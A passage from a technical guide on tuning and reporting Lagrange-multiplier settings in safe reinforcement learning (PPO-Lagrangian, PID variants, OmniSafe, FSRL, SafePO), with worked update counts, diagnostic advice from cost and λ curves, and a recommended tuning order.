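The running example has a steady gap of 35, or 700 unsafe steps over the limit per batch. The table shows how many updates λ takes to pass 2, assuming each update uses the full gap and the uncertain defaults are right.

| Rule | Updates until λ passes 2 | Unsafe steps over the limit by then |
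|---|---|---|
| Clipped, plain steps of 0.035, from 1 (Spoor and colleagues' formula) | 1 | 700 |
| Three-term controller with FSRL's gains, from 0 | 1, and for good after 15 | 10,500 by the 15th |
| Softplus, Adam at 0.05, from 1 (Safety Starter Agents) | 27 | 18,900 |
| Clipped, Adam at 0.035, from 1 (Spoor and colleagues with Adam) | 29 | 20,300 |
| Clipped, Adam at 0.035, from 0.001 (OmniSafe and SafePO) | 58 | 40,600 |
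| Controller with both gains at 0.0001, from 1 (Spoor and colleagues) | 285 | 199,500 |

Three of these rows have the same nominal step size of 0.035, yet they need 1, 29 and 58 updates. The two controllers differ even more, although papers might describe both as "PID Lagrangian".

FSRL's row has two numbers because FSRL sets the previous gap to zero before training, so the first update treats the whole gap of 35 as a sudden increase. λ jumps to 5.27, falls to 1.79 at the next update, and passes 2 again at the fifteenth. An agent that is unsafe from its first batch therefore trains for one batch with 84% of the weight on cost. This probably does little harm, but the initial spike in a plot of λ can look like a bug.

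To raise the multiplier from 1 to 2 in 27 updates, a program would need a step size of 0.05 with softplus and Adam, 0.037 with clipping and Adam, 0.026 in log-space with Adam and the loss on z, or 0.001 with clipping and plain steps. These step sizes match only at a gap of 35. At a gap of 5, the three Adam versions would still take 27 updates, but the plain one would take 189. Copying a learning rate from another program without its other settings is therefore, in effect, an arbitrary choice.

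Safe RLHF needs a separate calculation because its cost is a harmfulness score, for which a gap of 35 would be unrealistically large. At a steady violation of 1, its formula raises λ from 1 to above 2 in six updates and to the cap of 5 in nine.

λ = 2 doesn't mean the same thing in every program either. FSRL's version of PPO-Lagrangian standardizes the reward and cost advantages separately in each minibatch, as FSRL's code shows. At λ = 2, a cost advantage one standard deviation above average therefore outweighs a reward advantage of the same relative size by two to one. In a program that uses raw advantages, the balance depends on the units of the task.

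Batch size also changes the count. With 4,000 steps per batch instead of 20,000, the 58 Adam updates use 232,000 environment steps instead of 1.16 million. But each update then averages over 4 episodes instead of 20, which more than doubles the noise in the measured cost. In *Safety First*, a student project at Carleton College, Bradie, Haas and colleagues varied the settings of OmniSafe's algorithms on a navigation task and a running humanoid. They found that steps per epoch had the largest effect, and that raising it drastically improved the safe algorithms. Larger batches also give the policy and the critics better data, so the improvement can't be credited to the multiplier alone.

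### Reading cost, λ and return together

Published tuning advice mostly gives the direction in which to change a setting. OmniSafe's guide warns about the starting value and the step size together, so a programmer with a bad run still has to work out which of the two is wrong. The diagnoses below follow from the update rules, and apart from the results cited with them, nobody seems to have tested them as a procedure.

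The useful plot shows unsmoothed episode cost (with the limit marked), λ and return against environment steps. Both libraries log the data for this plot. OmniSafe records λ after every update, and FSRL also logs the factor 1 / (1 + λ), which is the weight on reward.

When λ rises late, cost stays above the limit for a long stretch. The shape of the climb usually shows which update rule is in use. A straight line with a slope of η per update points to clipped Adam, a climb that is steeper when the violation is worse points to plain steps, and a long flat stretch followed by a sharp bend points to softplus or log-space. The starting value is the setting to change first, because it affects only the opening of the run, while a larger step also changes how λ behaves after it has caught up. The exception is a clipped multiplier with plain steps of 0.035 on episode costs, where raising the start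 by 1 saves less than one batch. A long delay there suggests that the gap is in the wrong units.

In one result from Spoor and colleagues, λ may never have reached the value the task needs. On the Goal task with a limit of 10, dual ascent ended with a return of 6.6 and a cost of 9.1, while the three-term controller ended with a return of 22.3 and a cost of 27.5. At the controller's gain of 0.0001, a steady gap of 17.5 raises λ by about 0.0017 per batch, or roughly 3 over the whole run. Starting from 1, λ would finish near 4, below the 4.67 needed at that limit. They don't show the multiplier's curve, so this is a guess, but it would explain the controller's high return.

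If the cost still doesn't fall after λ has risen well past any plausible λ*, the policy is the bottleneck, and a faster multiplier would only cause a larger overshoot later. Possible causes include the cost critic, the early-stopping threshold on policy change, and PPO's clipping, which was the suspected cause in an ICLR Blogposts replication.

**Slow cycles.** Cost swings around the limit over many batches, and λ lags behind it. The averaging window is worth checking first, because its delay alone could keep the swings going. With a five-batch window, the measured costs are on average two batches old, and a full swing in the toy loop at η = 0.035 lasts only 15 batches. After that, as in the Safety Gym sweep, the first setting to raise is the proportional gain, or η if the program has no such gain.

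**High λ, flat return.** Cost is close to zero, far below the limit, and the agent has stopped improving. In the ICLR Blogposts experiments, a robot trained with λ fixed at 10 or 100 met the torque limit by standing still and applying no torque. With a learned multiplier, the curve of λ shows why it is too high. If λ was high from the first batch, the starting value is too high. If λ rose sharply during an early violation and has been falling slowly since, the cause is windup, and a cap is the first thing to try.

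FSRL's controller is less prone to windup than plain ascent. When the cost drops to zero against a limit of 25, its proportional term immediately subtracts 1.25 from λ. This takes λ straight to zero unless the running total of gaps exceeds about 2,500, which takes 71 batches at the example's gap.

If λ has come back down and return is still flat, the policy has probably stopped exploring, and changing the multiplier mid-run is unlikely to restart exploration. A new run with a lower initial λ is the better test. A high λ is not a fault when the cost is near the limit and return is still growing, because the task then has a high λ*.

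**If λ is near zero** and the cost is below the limit, nothing is wrong, and an unconstrained PPO run will confirm this. If the cost is above the limit, the multiplier is broken or nearly so. The most likely causes are a softplus or log-space multiplier that started near zero and whose loss is written in terms of λ, and a cost measured per time step instead of per episode. In the running example, a per-step gap of 0.035 raises a plain multiplier by about 0.6 over all 500 updates.

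Printing λ before and after one update shows whether it changes by η times the gap. The first setting to change is the starting value for a softplus or log-space multiplier, and the cost measure for a clipped one. The cost limit is also worth checking, because FSRL's default is infinite and a run that doesn't set it has no constraint to enforce.

If λ stays at its cap while the cost remains above the limit, the cap is the setting to change. Doubling it tests whether it was too low. If the cost then falls, the optimal multiplier λ* lies above the old cap. If the cost doesn't change, the agent may be unable to meet the limit or the policy may have stopped learning, and raising the cap again would only make the penalty heavier.

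Caps don't transfer between projects any better than learning rates do. The Safe RLHF script's cap of 5 leaves reward at least one sixth of the weight. That may suit a language model that has to remain helpful, but the same cap would be too low for the button task at a limit of 10.

### An order for tuning

Some settings change the meaning of others, so it makes sense to first fix everything that alters the units of η: the cost measure and its averaging window, the batch size, the optimizer, the storage of λ, the division by 1 + λ, and any normalization of rewards and costs. SafePO's documentation reports that normalizing observations consistently helped, while normalizing rewards did not always help, particularly on the Hopper and Walker2d velocity tasks. Reward normalization also changes λ*, so switching it on after tuning η means tuning η again.

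The next step is a few runs without a penalty. They show whether the limit restricts the agent at all, and they give the typical gap g that λ will face. From g, a programmer can set η by deciding how many batches N the multiplier should take to rise by 1:

η = 1 / (N × g) for plain steps on a clipped λ, and η = 1 / N for Adam.

For N = 10 and a gap of 35, that gives a step size of about 0.003 for plain steps and 0.1 for Adam. These are only middle values for a sweep, because λ does not have to rise by exactly 1, and Adam at 0.1 may change λ too much once the agent is near the limit. A reasonable first range is from three times smaller to three times larger.

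The starting value and the step size both affect early violation, so the guide's advice can't separate their effects. But the starting value matters mostly until λ has caught up, while the step size matters throughout training. It is therefore cleaner to choose η first, using the size of the cost swings and the return in the second half of training, and then to choose λ0 using the violation that remains in the first half. For λ0, it is enough to begin with a value near zero, and also 1 if the program balances the gradients or standardizes the two advantages separately.

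If slow swings remain at the best η, the proportional term comes next. The cap should come last, because setting it earlier can hide a bad step size. It should be several times the largest λ seen in successful runs.

Running every combination of three step sizes and two starting values with five seeds takes 30 runs, about an eighth as many as Spoor and colleagues needed for each sweep of fixed multipliers. With five seeds, the best of the six settings may have come out ahead partly by luck, so it should be rerun with new seeds before it is compared with another method.

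A project that trains on real equipment would need a different order. Each unsafe step there does harm, so it would be better to start λ high, lower it between runs, and accept the lost return. Training could also use a stricter limit than the real one, an option Spoor and colleagues raise because Lagrangian methods don't strictly enforce their limits.

### What to report with the results

Others can reproduce the multiplier if a paper gives all seven columns, the cost limit, the cost measure and its averaging window. The learning rate alone is not enough. Adding the library's name is not enough either, because the configuration can override every default, so the exact version and the configuration file belong with the results.

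A comparison should report the cost rate alongside the final cost. Suppose two agents use clipped Adam with a step size of 0.035, one starting λ at 0.001 and the other at 1, and both settle exactly at the limit of 25 as soon as λ passes 2. Their final costs are identical, but over 10 million steps their cost rates are 0.029 and 0.027, because the agent that started lower took about 20,000 more unsafe steps. The difference is clearer in the summed violation, which is twice as large for that agent, so it is worth reporting too.

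Ray and colleagues argued that any such measure should count everything the agent does during training, not only separate test episodes. Earlier papers had often compared methods by looking at their learning curves and preferring those with fewer or smaller spikes. *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, which compares five policy-gradient algorithms, does not evaluate safe exploration during training, although its environments could be used to measure it. When a comparison leaves out safety during training, a multiplier that started far too low can score as well as one that started well.

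Averages over seeds can also mislead. In the button task with a cost limit of 25, Spoor and colleagues' controller had a mean cost of 24.85, which counts as safe, with a standard deviation of 8.39 across ten seeds. If the costs were spread roughly evenly around the mean, about half of those agents broke the limit. A table could easily show this by including the share of seeds that met the limit.

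One cost limit per task is too few, because the ranking of methods in that study changed with the limit. For each task, Spoor and colleagues recommend at least one limit where the return falls steeply as the limit tightens and one where it hardly changes. They suggest 20 and 150 for Circle, 15 and 40 for Goal, 50 and 150 for Button, 10 and 50 for Push, and 5 and 400 for the velocity tasks, with 200 as well for Hopper.

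The baseline needs the same sweep of step size and starting value as the new method. If the researchers tune the new method on the task but take PPO-Lagrangian from a library, the baseline's multiplier, λ, may spend the first 58 batches climbing from 0.001 to 2. The new method can then look safer during training only because its penalty began earlier. Running the same number of settings and seeds for both methods, and reporting the whole grid instead of only the best cell, would remove most of that advantage. Plots of λ for both methods would show readers whether the baseline's multiplier had caught up.
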